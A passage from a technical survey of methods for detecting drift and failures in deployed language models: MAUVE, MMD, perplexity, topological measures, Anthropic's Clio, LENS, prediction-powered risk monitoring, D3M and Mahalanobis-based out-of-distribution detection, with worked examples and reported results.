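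Pillutla and colleagues agree that the formula matters little, since several alternatives ranked the systems almost identically. They attribute the method's success to the embedding. Replacing the clusters with nearest-neighbour or classifier-based estimates on the same embeddings gave nearly as good results, but replacing the embeddings with a score for shared three-token sequences lowered the correlation with human judgement from 0.857 to 0.500.

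This second set of experiments is more informative on the disputed point. Pimentel and colleagues had compared clusters of embeddings with statistical models of word sequences, which changed the embedding and the clustering together, so they could not separate the two effects. But clustering does seem to help in some cases. Pillutla and colleagues also tried a distance based on how far one set of embeddings must be moved to match the other. Under this distance, longer machine-written texts wrongly appeared closer to human writing, and grouping the embeddings into clusters corrected the error.

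A measure can also agree with human ratings and still miss a given failure. GloVe, an older embedding that gives each word a single fixed vector, had a correlation of 0.928, higher than GPT-2's. But averaging GloVe vectors ignores word order, so a monitor built on these averages would not detect an assistant scrambling the words of its answers.

Other embeddings lose different information. MAUVE normally represents a text by the model's internal state after the last token. In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) replaced random tokens near the beginning of texts, and MAUVE did not detect the change. Averaging the states over the whole text solved that problem, but the score was then already close to zero when junk tokens were inserted at a rate of 10%, so it could not distinguish moderate damage from severe damage. Their measure, SOL, keeps the vectors of all tokens and compares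 the resulting clouds along many random lines, which reduces the calculation to sorting numbers. In their tests, it detected the early changes and agreed with human rankings better than MAUVE did.

Some embedding models process only the beginning of a long text. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) lists several popular ones with default limits of 256 tokens or fewer, including one with a limit of 75. If an assistant's answers go wrong only after the third paragraph, a monitor using such a model would compare only the text before the errors.

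Text length can largely determine a MAUVE score. *GEMCo* (2026), a study of counselling messages, split one collection at its median message length and compared the halves. The score was 0.060, close to that for texts with nothing in common. A team that asks its assistant to be briefer will therefore probably get a low score even if the advice stays the same.

Sample size also affects the score. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that two samples from the same distribution may score below 1, and advises comparing only scores from samples of equal size and averaging several runs. Pillutla and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 texts per sample, each preferably at least 512 tokens long, but many customer-support replies are shorter than that. They found that small samples make scores too high, whereas *GEMCo* reports that scores rise with sample size. The number of clusters may explain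 the conflict. *GEMCo* kept it fixed at 25, so adding texts mainly reduced the noise in each cluster's share. Under the usual rule, the number of clusters grows with the sample, which also makes the comparison finer.

### Kernels and trained classifiers

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no clusters. It compares every text with every other using a kernel, k(x, y), which scores how similar two texts are:

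MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and E denotes an average. The first two terms measure similarity within each distribution, and the last measures similarity between them. With m reference texts and n current ones, the usual estimate is

MMD² ≈ [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

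A permutation test then supplies the p-value.

For example, the kernel for the shop's messages could be 1 when two messages are in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. Average similarity is then 0.38 within the first period, 0.34 within the second and 0.35 between them, so MMD² = 0.38 + 0.34 − 0.70 = 0.02. Merging the delivery and cancellation clusters reduces MMD² to zero, as it did with the stability index.

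Kernels can also work directly on strings, as does the Hamming kernel of Gao and colleagues, which counts positions where two answers have the same symbol. For embeddings, the usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

The bandwidth σ sets how close two texts must be to count as similar. If it is very large, all texts look alike and the test mostly compares averages. If it is very small, only near-duplicates count, which brings back the problems of exact matching.

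Many programs set the bandwidth σ to the median distance between pairs of texts. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, shows that this can make MMD much less sensitive than a smaller σ would. He took windows of 200 real embeddings, made them less diverse, and then stretched them so that their average and covariance (the spread of the cloud in each direction) matched the original exactly. He measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered window scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. MMD's AUC was 0.60 with σ at the median distance and 1.00 with σ at a quarter of that distance or less.

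Kaleche also replaced a few per cent of a window with a tight group of points of known radius, and found that the best bandwidth was typically close to that radius, with a median ratio of 1.12 over 26 trials. Someone monitoring live traffic doesn't know the size of the next change, so it is more practical to test several bandwidths together. Kaleche describes this as a standard approach that takes little compute.

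Training a classifier avoids the need to choose a bandwidth. The analyst labels each text "reference" or "current", trains a model to predict the label from the embedding, and measures its accuracy on held-out texts. If nothing changed, the accuracy should be about 50%. For the shop's three clusters, the best possible classifier would guess "current" for cancellations and "reference" for delivery questions, and would be right 55% of the time. That accuracy is clear evidence of change on 1,000 held-out messages, but not on 100. With the merged clusters, no classifier could do better than 50%.

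Evidently AI, a company that makes monitoring software, compared several ways of detecting embedding drift and recommends a classifier as a good default. However, a classifier can also detect trivial differences. If every prompt includes the date, a classifier that reads the text can separate April from May perfectly, even if nothing else has changed. Pillutla and colleagues cite a similar problem with images, where neural networks working on raw pixels separated real pictures from generated ones perfectly by exploiting artefacts. They avoid this by using a simple linear model on fixed embeddings, but that model misses any differences the embeddings don't capture.

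A version based on nearest neighbours needs no training. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) counts how many reference points have another reference point as their nearest neighbour in the pooled sample. If each period has 1,000 texts and nothing has changed, about half should. A much higher share means that the reference texts have become separate from the current ones. The test was competitive with kernel methods at detecting machine-written text and unsupported answers. Those experiments compared prompts with responses, or human text with machine text, which may differ more than texts from the same service in two different months.

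### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a fixed language model, the scorer. For a text of L tokens and a scorer R,

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) Σₗ log R(xₗ | x₁, …, xₗ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 17 means the scorer was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. A monitor can compute perplexity for each answer and compare the scores from the two periods with a KS test. A sharp rise may indicate garbled output or an unfamiliar language.

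The average alone is a poor measure of distance. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, split it into two parts. If a system produces texts of length L from a distribution G, then

L × log(average perplexity) = H(G) + KL(G‖R)

H(G) is the entropy, or variety, of the system's output, and the second term measures the output's distance from the scorer. Perplexity therefore falls if the system becomes more like the scorer, but also if it becomes more repetitive. A system gets the best possible score by always producing the single text to which the scorer assigns the highest probability.

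To show how easy the measure is to fool, they built a generator that lists the 400 commonest tokens in order of frequency and starts again when it reaches the end:

| Source of text | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Real web pages | 17.1 | 1.000 |
| Plaid, a trained language model | 20.7 | 0.896 |
| The repeating list | 19.6 | 0.004 |

The list scored better than the trained model on perplexity. Measuring the variety of tokens within each text, a common safeguard, did not help, because the list scored higher on this measure than real web pages. A KS test on the perplexities of individual texts would catch the list, because its output never changes and the perplexities would all be identical. Partial collapse is harder to detect. When Kornhardt and colleagues replaced a growing share of a sample with copies of one text, average perplexity improved and the variety within texts stayed the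 same.

Perplexity also depends on which model is the scorer. When GPT-2 Large was the scorer, its own text had a perplexity of 7.5, while text from the larger and more capable GPT-2 XL had 8.5. An assistant upgraded to a better model could therefore seem to have got worse, only because the scorer assigns lower probability to the new model's style.

### Depth and the shape of the cloud

Statistical depth measures how central a text is within a collection. *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings* (2023) applies it to embeddings to rank texts from most to least typical. To look for drift, an analyst can score the texts from both periods by their depth in the reference sample, compare the scores, and then read the least central texts to see what is unusual about them. But depth measures only how far a text is from the centre, not in which direction,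 so the scores could stay the same if complaints in Spanish were replaced by equally unusual requests for poems.

Persistent homology describes the shape of the whole cloud of embeddings. It places a ball around each point and grows all the balls at the same rate. As they grow, separate groups merge, and rings of points form loops that later fill in. The algorithm records the size of the balls when each group or loop appears and disappears. The record for groups is called H₀, and the one for loops H₁. A monitor can compare the records from two periods by calculating the smallest total adjustment that turns one into the other, known as the Wasserstein distance.

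*Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* (Yang, 2026) compared eight such features with six conventional measures. The tests used two datasets, two embedding models and three kinds of artificial drift, designed to avoid a shift in the average embedding that conventional detectors could easily find. Conventional measures did better when the drift changed the mix of subtopics while roughly preserving the average. When the drift changed the style of the texts, every method had only moderate power. When it rearranged the embeddings while keeping their average exactly fixed, the Wasserstein distance between H₀ records reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.782 for the best conventional measure, MMD with an RBF kernel.

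That advantage may not survive a better choice of bandwidth, given that bandwidth alone moved MMD's AUC from 0.60 to 1.00 in Kaleche's experiment. Kaleche ran his own comparison of topological and simpler measures on the windows whose average and covariance he had kept fixed. He set each detector's threshold to give false alarms on 1% of unaltered windows:

| Detector | Share of altered windows detected | Milliseconds per window |
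|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis (how heavy the cloud's tails are) | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| KS test on distance from the centre | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| MMD, well-chosen bandwidth | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Total persistence (homology) | 0.75 | 4.64 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| First persistence landscape (homology) | 0.00 | 4.64 |

The two homology rows summarise the same record in different ways, so a poor result for one does not show that the whole approach fails. The KS test on distance from the centre is close to a depth-based test, and it did very well with almost no computation. When Kaleche altered the embeddings to evade several of the detectors, kurtosis fell to an AUC of 0.61, the KS test reached 0.95, and MMD stayed at 1.00.

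Kaleche stresses how much computation homology requires, but a few milliseconds for 200 texts is little compared with the time needed to embed them. The stronger reason to prefer MMD is that it detected more. Both studies tested artificial changes, and Kaleche altered the vectors directly, so real texts might not produce the patterns he tested. *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning* (Bruin, 2025) used both synthetic and production data. In the synthetic tests, metrics that compare vectors directly responded quickly to small shifts but soon reached their maximum values, so they can detect drift early but give little indication of how large it has become.

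### When the embedding model changes

Every measure based on embeddings assumes that the same text always gets the same vector. Updating the embedding model breaks this assumption. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), which examines safety classifiers that work on embeddings, models the possible changes to the vectors as random noise, a shift in one direction, or a transformation such as a rotation.

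If the new embeddings are a rotation of the old ones, the distance between every pair of texts stays the same, so the new embeddings are as informative as the old ones. But a message whose vector was (1, 0) in April might have the vector (0, 1) in May, and the similarity between those two vectors is 0, not 1. If a monitor compares stored vectors from April with new ones from May, MMD or a trained classifier will show a large change even if customers sent the same messages and the assistant gave the same answers. Cluster shares are meaningless too, because the old centres no longer mark the same topics.

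The remedy is to embed the reference texts again with the new model, rebuild the clusters and recalculate the alarm thresholds, which requires the original texts. A company that deletes customers' messages after 30 days and keeps only the vectors has to collect a new reference sample.

Scores from before and after an update to the embedding model are not comparable, because the two models preserve different information about the text. *MAUVE* found that embeddings from the language model RoBERTa lowered the scores of text from small generators more than embeddings from GPT-2 did. *ACTG-ARL* found that weaker embedding models gave the same synthetic texts higher MAUVE scores. A team can run both embedding models on the same texts for a few weeks to learn how much of a jump in the chart comes from the update.

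If an outside company provides the embeddings, it may change the model without notice. A simple check is to embed the same few hundred texts every day and compare the vectors directly. Since the texts never change, any lasting difference must come from the embedding service.

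## Drift in prompts and whether it lowers quality

A shop that compares the messages customers sent its assistant in April and May will nearly always find a difference if there are enough messages. Customers ask about garden furniture in spring and returns in January, and most such changes need no action. The shop mainly wants to know whether the assistant now gives worse answers.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

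Let r(x) be the probability that the assistant answers prompt x wrongly. Its overall error rate is then the sum of π(x)r(x) over all prompts. If the prompt distribution moves from π to π′ and the assistant stays the same, the error rate changes by

Σₓ (π′(x) − π(x)) r(x)

The shift is harmful if this sum is positive and large enough to matter. Suppose the assistant gets 5% of delivery and account questions wrong, but 80% of questions about customs duties:

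| Period | Delivery | Accounts | Customs | Stability index against April | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0 | 6.5% |
| May, after a new login page | 30% | 68% | 2% | 0.38 | 6.5% |
| May, after a launch abroad | 58% | 36% | 6% | 0.05 | 9.5% |

The new login page causes a major shift by the usual rule of thumb but does no harm. The launch abroad raises the number of wrong answers by almost half, but its index value still counts as stable. No measure computed from prompts alone can show which shift is harmful, because the harm depends on r as well as π.

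Naveed and colleagues warn that although a monitor can measure a change in a model's outputs without labels (correct answers or human verdicts), the change alone does not establish worse performance. In the login example, the assistant would write far more about passwords than before, but every answer could still be as good as in April.

### Summarising traffic under privacy limits

To estimate π, a company first has to summarise its traffic. A popular assistant receives millions of messages a day, many of them private, so employees can't just read them. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, built a system called Clio to summarise them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

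Clio first extracts attributes called facets from each conversation. Ordinary code can compute some, such as the number of turns. For others, such as the task the user wants done, Claude reads the conversation and writes a short summary. Clio turns the summaries into embeddings and groups them with k-means, often into thousands of clusters. Claude then reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to help with writing a dark comedy.

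Four safeguards limit what analysts can see. Clio prompts Claude to leave out private details when it summarises a conversation, and again when it describes a cluster. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with a known mix of topics. Clio identified the right category for 94% of them, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy check on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. They estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

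Real traffic is probably harder to sort than the artificial conversations, each of which came from a single category. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, but the system can put each conversation in only one cluster.

The strength of Clio's privacy protection is in dispute. Anthropic hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks on a set of published clusters and could not identify any user. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) consider that audit inadequate. In *CLIOPATRA*, they recovered private details from up to 65% of the synthetic medical chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio.

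The safeguards also make Clio less sensitive to new kinds of request. If the minimum cluster size were 50 conversations, a new topic would have to make up at least 0.02% of a sample of 250,000 conversations to get its own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. After the Imperial College audit, Anthropic decided to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies with outside researchers, so small new topics will take longer to appear in those studies.

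For its own safety work, Anthropic switches off Clio's size limits and final privacy check, but lets only a small number of authorised staff see the results. In one analysis, Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a coordinated network, which Anthropic banned.

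Clusters can also show where a system performs badly. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations flagged by Anthropic's safety classifiers. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. In the clusters where they disagreed, the classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison gives a rough estimate of r for each cluster, although the reference scores come from another model.

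### Comparing cluster sizes between periods

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In a 2026 pilot, the company let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. METR used a sample from the weeks before and after a model release to compare how people used Claude in the two periods.

According to Anthropic's guide for these researchers, two runs on the same data produce different clusters, which makes drift harder to measure. Small differences in the wording of Claude's summaries can split one topic across several clusters, and the system merges clusters that are too small to publish. If an analyst clustered April and May separately and found that "tax questions" had grown from 2% to 3%, the cluster's boundary might have changed rather than the traffic. Clustering both months together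 and then calculating the topic's share of each month's traffic avoids this problem, and Clio's interface can show such a breakdown over time.

Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. Claude answers the same multiple-choice question about every conversation, the system counts the answers, and open-ended clusters serve only to show what each category contains. The counts depend heavily on how the question is worded. If it asks what Claude did wrong and offers no option for "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every conversation, however trivial. This bias may roughly cancel out when an analyst compares two months, if the traffic is similar and the same model answers the question in the same way, but an update to that model could make users' behaviour appear to have changed.

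Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, where they could read the underlying text. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic because the prompts differed, with more casual and creative use in WildChat. Nobody outside Anthropic could read the Claude conversations to find the errors.

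The system's published accuracy figures also cover only topics. Anthropic did not validate the system on questions about how Claude behaved or how users felt, and warns against citing the figures for those questions. The system therefore provides better evidence of what people are asking than of whether the answers have got worse.

### Testing models on shifted prompts

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured shifts in real prompts and their effect on answers. Their framework, LENS, simulates a company that trains a model on its past users' prompts and then receives different prompts.

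They took their prompts from WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to use their conversations. Keeping only unique opening prompts in English, with the first answer to each, left 479,000 pairs. Seegmiller and Preum divided these in three ways:

- **Time.** They sorted the prompts by date and cut them into 12 equal blocks, which they call months. A model trained on months 0 to 2 might face prompts from month 5.
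- **User group.** They treated each IP address as one user and grouped users by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. This gave eight groups with enough data.
- **Place.** They used nine cities, states and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

This gave 192 combinations of training and test prompts. In each one, they compared the model with a rival that had the same base model and the same amount of training, but was trained on different prompts of the same kind as those in the test. For a test on Tokyo prompts, for example, they compared a model trained on California prompts with one trained on other Tokyo prompts. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which answer was better or declared a tie. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the rival won.

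Seegmiller and Preum repeated this with three base models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B. With 27 sets of training prompts, that meant 81 models trained on out-of-date or mismatched prompts, and 57,600 comparisons in total. The averages were:

| Type of shift | Combinations | MAUVE | Losses | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Between user groups | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
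| Between places | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random splits | 72 | 0.96 | not measured | not measured | not measured |

All three MAUVE averages are far below the score for random splits, so the prompts shifted in all three ways. The three base models gave similar results, and the larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one.

The average loss rate across all combinations was 73%. The rate measures how often the judge preferred the rival's answer, not how much better that answer was. Two equally good models would each win half of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. In the tests over time, the model with older training data won about 46% of such comparisons, which is a modest disadvantage.

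LENS estimates the benefit of having trained on the new kind of prompt. It doesn't compare one model's answers to old prompts with its answers to new ones, which is what "quality has fallen since launch" would normally mean. A company's model could handle this year's prompts as well as last year's and still lose most comparisons with a model trained on this year's prompts.

### Does a bigger shift do more harm?

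Within each type of shift, larger drift in prompts often came with lower quality. As the gap between the training months and the test month grew, MAUVE, which measures how similar two sets of text are, fell, and the share of comparisons the model lost rose. California and Tokyo prompts were unusually similar for two places, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and the model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California prompts, compared with an average of 88% between places.

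The relationship between MAUVE and loss rate did not hold across types of drift. User groups differed least by MAUVE, but moving between them produced almost the same loss rate as moving between places, where the prompts had almost nothing in common. A MAUVE score of 0.54 went with a loss rate of 77% in the Tokyo-California comparison, but with an average of 44% over time. A company that used past months to estimate how much drift its model could tolerate would badly misjudge the effect of a new group of users.

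Other distances would not have helped much. Perplexity was slightly lower for prompts from a different user group than for prompts from a random split, although the models lost 87% of those comparisons. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the base models had seen so much text in their original training that few prompts had high perplexity.

Part of the contrast between drift over time and the other two types comes from the design of the tests. In a test on month 5, the rival had trained on a random sample from months 0 to 5, so only about a sixth of its examples came from month 5, whereas in a test on a user group, all the rival's examples came from that group. The rivals in the time tests therefore had less of an advantage, which probably made drift over time look less harmful than the other two types.

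The experiments on user groups and places had much more similar designs, so the comparison between them is fairer. But in both, the models won only 1% or 2% of comparisons and tied about 9%, so the loss rate could not have risen much even if moving between places did more damage than moving between user groups. A score for the quality of each answer would have been more informative than a count of wins.

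Losing 87% and winning 2% is also surprisingly lopsided for two models with the same base and equal amounts of training. Repetition may explain some of it. Seegmiller and Preum print two sample prompts from Pennsylvania, and both ask for scripts about college sports. The two they print as typical of Massachusetts, or of its contrast with Pennsylvania, both ask for "vividly detailed" stories. They also found variations of one template several times among the prompts of high-volume users. If a few people wrote much of a group's text, the rival model would have trained on near-copies of the test prompts, even with exact duplicates removed. The loss rate would then partly measure the rival's familiarity with those users' prompts.

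The training answers came from several OpenAI models, so groups may also have differed in which model had answered them. The language filter let some other languages through, as one of the Paris examples is in French. The judge was a language model, and Seegmiller and Preum acknowledge the limitations of this method. A loss rate for random splits would have helped check that the procedure gives even results when nothing has shifted.

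The models were small even when the study came out, and each learned from at most 10,000 examples. The results are most relevant to a company that trains a small model for a narrow audience, such as one hospital's patients. A large general-purpose assistant has learned from far more varied prompts and would probably lose much less quality when its users change.

### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

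Since the size of a shift is an unreliable guide to harm, a monitor can try to estimate the error rate directly. Having people check every answer is too expensive, and a language model that checks them makes mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines human and machine checking. A machine labels a large number of answers, and people label a few to show how far off the machine's labels are.

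At each time step, suppose there are N prompts with only machine labels ỹ, and n prompts with both machine labels and human labels y. The function ℓ is 1 if the monitored model's answer f(x) disagrees with the label and 0 if it agrees. The estimated error rate is

R̂ = (η/N) Σⱼ ℓ(f(xⱼ), ỹⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) − (η/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ)

where j runs over the N machine-labelled prompts and i over the n that people have also labelled. The number η sets how much weight the machine labels get. With η = 0, the formula uses human labels alone.

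For example, suppose a machine finds errors in 8% of 1,500 answers. A human reviewer and the machine then both check another 100 answers. The reviewer finds errors in 12 of them and the machine in 9. With η = 1, the estimate is 8% + 12% − 9% = 11%. If the reviewer and the machine disagreed about five of the 100 answers, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the human labels alone. Without the machine, the same precision would take about twice as many human labels.

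The estimate is correct on average however bad the machine labels are, because the last two terms measure and remove their bias. Bad labels only make the estimate noisier. Zhang and colleagues reduce this noise by choosing η from recent data, giving the machine labels more weight when they have closely matched the human ones. They use only data from before the current step, because choosing η after seeing the current labels could introduce a new bias.

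The human-labelled prompts have to be a random sample of the traffic. If reviewers read only conversations that customers complained about, they would find far more errors than usual, and the correction would overestimate the error rate in the rest of the traffic.

To decide when to raise an alarm, the monitor averages the estimates from all steps since launch and compares the result with the error rate before launch:

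average R̂ − w > R̂₀ + w₀ + ε

Here R̂₀ is the estimated error rate before launch, w and w₀ are margins for statistical error, and ε is the increase the company will tolerate. The margins keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long the monitor runs. Zhang and colleagues set a fairly permissive limit of 25% in most of their experiments.

The method was tested on a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered questions from standard benchmarks. Each step supplied one human-labelled question and 15 others. From step 200, the test included harder questions, chosen because a larger model had got them wrong. The average error rate crossed the tolerated limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at around step 500, and a monitor using only the human labels raised it at around step 530.

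That is a fairly small gain, and the alarm still came about 3,500 questions after the limit was crossed. Better machine labels helped more. With labels from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, the alarm came at step 509 on average, and with labels from GPT-4.1 it came at step 450. In a similar test on increasingly noisy images, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, human labels alone did so at about step 800, and a method with no human labels never raised one during the test.

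Averaging over all the time since launch also makes the monitor slower to detect a drop in quality the longer it has been running. In the question-answering test, after 200 normal steps, it took 80 steps of worse performance to push the average over the limit. If errors jump to a constant higher level, the same drop after 2,000 normal steps would take 800 steps to detect. Averaging since launch suits a company that cares about total errors over that period, but one that wants to catch a bad update quickly would need to restart the average regularly.

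### Disagreement as a substitute for labels

Labels sometimes aren't available in time, as with a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, which can't be checked for two weeks. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a method that looks for inputs on which slightly different versions of the model would disagree. The idea is that all reasonable versions should agree on familiar inputs, where the training data leave little doubt about the right prediction, but may disagree where the data provide less guidance.

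D3M creates these versions cheaply by replacing the model's last layer with one that produces a probability distribution over scores instead of a single set of scores. Each draw from the distribution acts as an alternative version. For a batch of m inputs, the disagreement rate of version k is

d(k) = (1/m) × (number of inputs where version k and the original model predict different categories)

The program draws many versions and records the highest disagreement rate among them. Before launch, it repeats this on many batches of ordinary data to measure how high the maximum usually gets. After launch, it does the same with each new batch and raises an alarm if the maximum is higher than, say, 90% of the pre-launch maximums. At this stage it needs neither labels nor the original training data, which is useful when those data are medical records.

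Nguyen and colleagues first tried D3M on three shifts that were known to make models worse, allowing false alarms on 10% of unshifted batches. They compared it with several other methods, including a version of MMD with a learned kernel and Detectron, an earlier method that also uses disagreement but needs the training data and extra training after launch. With batches of 50 inputs, the detection rates were:

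| Shift | D3M | Detectron | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 69% | 82% | 27% |
| A new test set of everyday images (CIFAR-10.1) | 74% | 83% | 5% |
| Tissue images from different hospitals | 99% | 96% | 69% |

The everyday images are a clear example of a shift that looks small but lowers quality. Their creators built the new test set to resemble the old one, and MMD detected the difference less often than its permitted false alarm rate. Both disagreement methods usually detected it. However, D3M was inconsistent on the heart disease data, where its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs.

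Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on hospital records. They used patients admitted before 2018 to train a model to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to patients from each later half-year. The patients changed over time but the model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more patients of other ages, performance fell clearly, and D3M and all the other methods raised the alarm. D3M's advantage on these data was therefore that it raised fewer alarms about the harmless shift.

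None of these tests involved free text. D3M needs a model that chooses from a fixed list of categories, and it needs access to that model's last layer. A developer who uses a language model through an API has neither. The developer could ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, but would have to decide which differences in wording count as disagreement. Agreement can also be misleading, since in Şenol's long conversations GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers kept agreeing until well after the model had lost most of its accuracy.

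Disagreement also does not detect concept drift. After the shop extends its refund period to 30 days, every version of its assistant may still confidently answer 14. Human reviewers can catch the error if they know about the new policy. In Zhang and colleagues' method, they would mark those answers wrong while a machine judge that lacked the new policy marked them right, and the correction would raise the estimated error rate.

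## Single unusual prompts and rare outputs

The distances in the last two sections compare large samples. A monitor may also have to assess one text at a time, for example to decide whether an assistant should answer a message or pass it to a person. It scores how unusual the text is compared with a reference sample, and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. They usually measure how well the scores separate anomalous texts from normal ones by AUROC, the same measure as Kaleche's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

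### Perplexity and distance from the reference

Perplexity is an obvious score to try, since a text that a model predicts poorly seems likely to be unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested it by giving texts from other sources to a model trained to summarise BBC news articles, then measuring the perplexity of the summaries. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC was 0.424, so by this score they looked slightly more normal than BBC articles. A common failure on CNN articles was a summary that read "All images are copyrighted".

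Ren and colleagues proposed using embeddings instead. They averaged the model's internal vectors over all the tokens in a text to get one vector z, then calculated the average μ and covariance Σ of these vectors for the training texts. The Mahalanobis distance, in the squared form they used, is

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text's embedding is from the average, relative to how much the reference embeddings vary in that direction. Suppose the reference embeddings have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A text 10 units from the average in the first direction has a squared distance of 1, while a text 5 units away in the second has a squared distance of 25.

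A text can also be far from the reference because it would be odd anywhere, for example because it is full of typing errors. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the text's distance from a broad background collection, such as general web pages:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

If a garbled message scores 60 against the reference and 58 against the background, its relative distance is only 2. A poem that scores 60 and 20 gets 40. These were the AUROCs for the summarisation model:

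| Source of text | Perplexity of summary | Mahalanobis distance of input | Relative distance of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 |
| 38 other news publishers | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.997 |
| Casual chats | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

Subtracting the background helped most with articles from other news publishers, which were the hardest to tell from the BBC's. In a similar test on a translation model, the relative distance failed on legal texts, with an AUROC of 0.389, perhaps because those texts shared so many words with the training data. In all these tests the anomalous texts came from a different source or genre, so they probably differed from normal text more consistently than a single odd message would.

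*AP-OOD* (2026) points out that averaging over tokens can also hide an anomaly. If one text has token values of −1 and +1 and another has 0 and 0, both average to 0, so no distance between averages can separate them. Averaging could likewise hide a short malicious instruction in a long, ordinary message.

The Mahalanobis distance also treats the reference texts as a single cluster, although a shop's messages may form several. A message halfway between the delivery and account clusters could be close to the overall average even if no customer had ever written anything like it. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem by measuring how far a text is from its k-th closest reference text. With k = 10, a message counts as normal if at least ten reference messages are close to it.

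### Why improbable does not mean unusual

A better language model would not fully solve the problem with perplexity, because the most probable texts are not the typical ones. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times more probable than any particular sequence with ten tails. Yet 100 heads comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, while exactly ten tails comes up in 13% of attempts, because about 17 trillion different sequences have ten tails. A detector that flags improbable sequences would not flag 100 heads, and it can similarly miss an assistant stuck repeating one phrase, because the repeated text can have low perplexity.

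A typicality test tries to fix this by flagging texts whose log probability is unusually high as well as those whose log probability is unusually low. It treats a text as normal if

|log p(x) + H| ≤ ε

where H is the entropy, the average value of −log p(x), and ε is a chosen tolerance. For the coin, H is about 32.5, while −log p(x) for 100 heads is only 10.5, so the test can flag it.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that both approaches have a deeper problem. For continuous data such as embeddings, models estimate a density, meaning probability per unit of space, and the density depends on how one measures the space. If a function f converts each value x into a new value without losing information, the new density in one dimension is

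p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |f′(x)|

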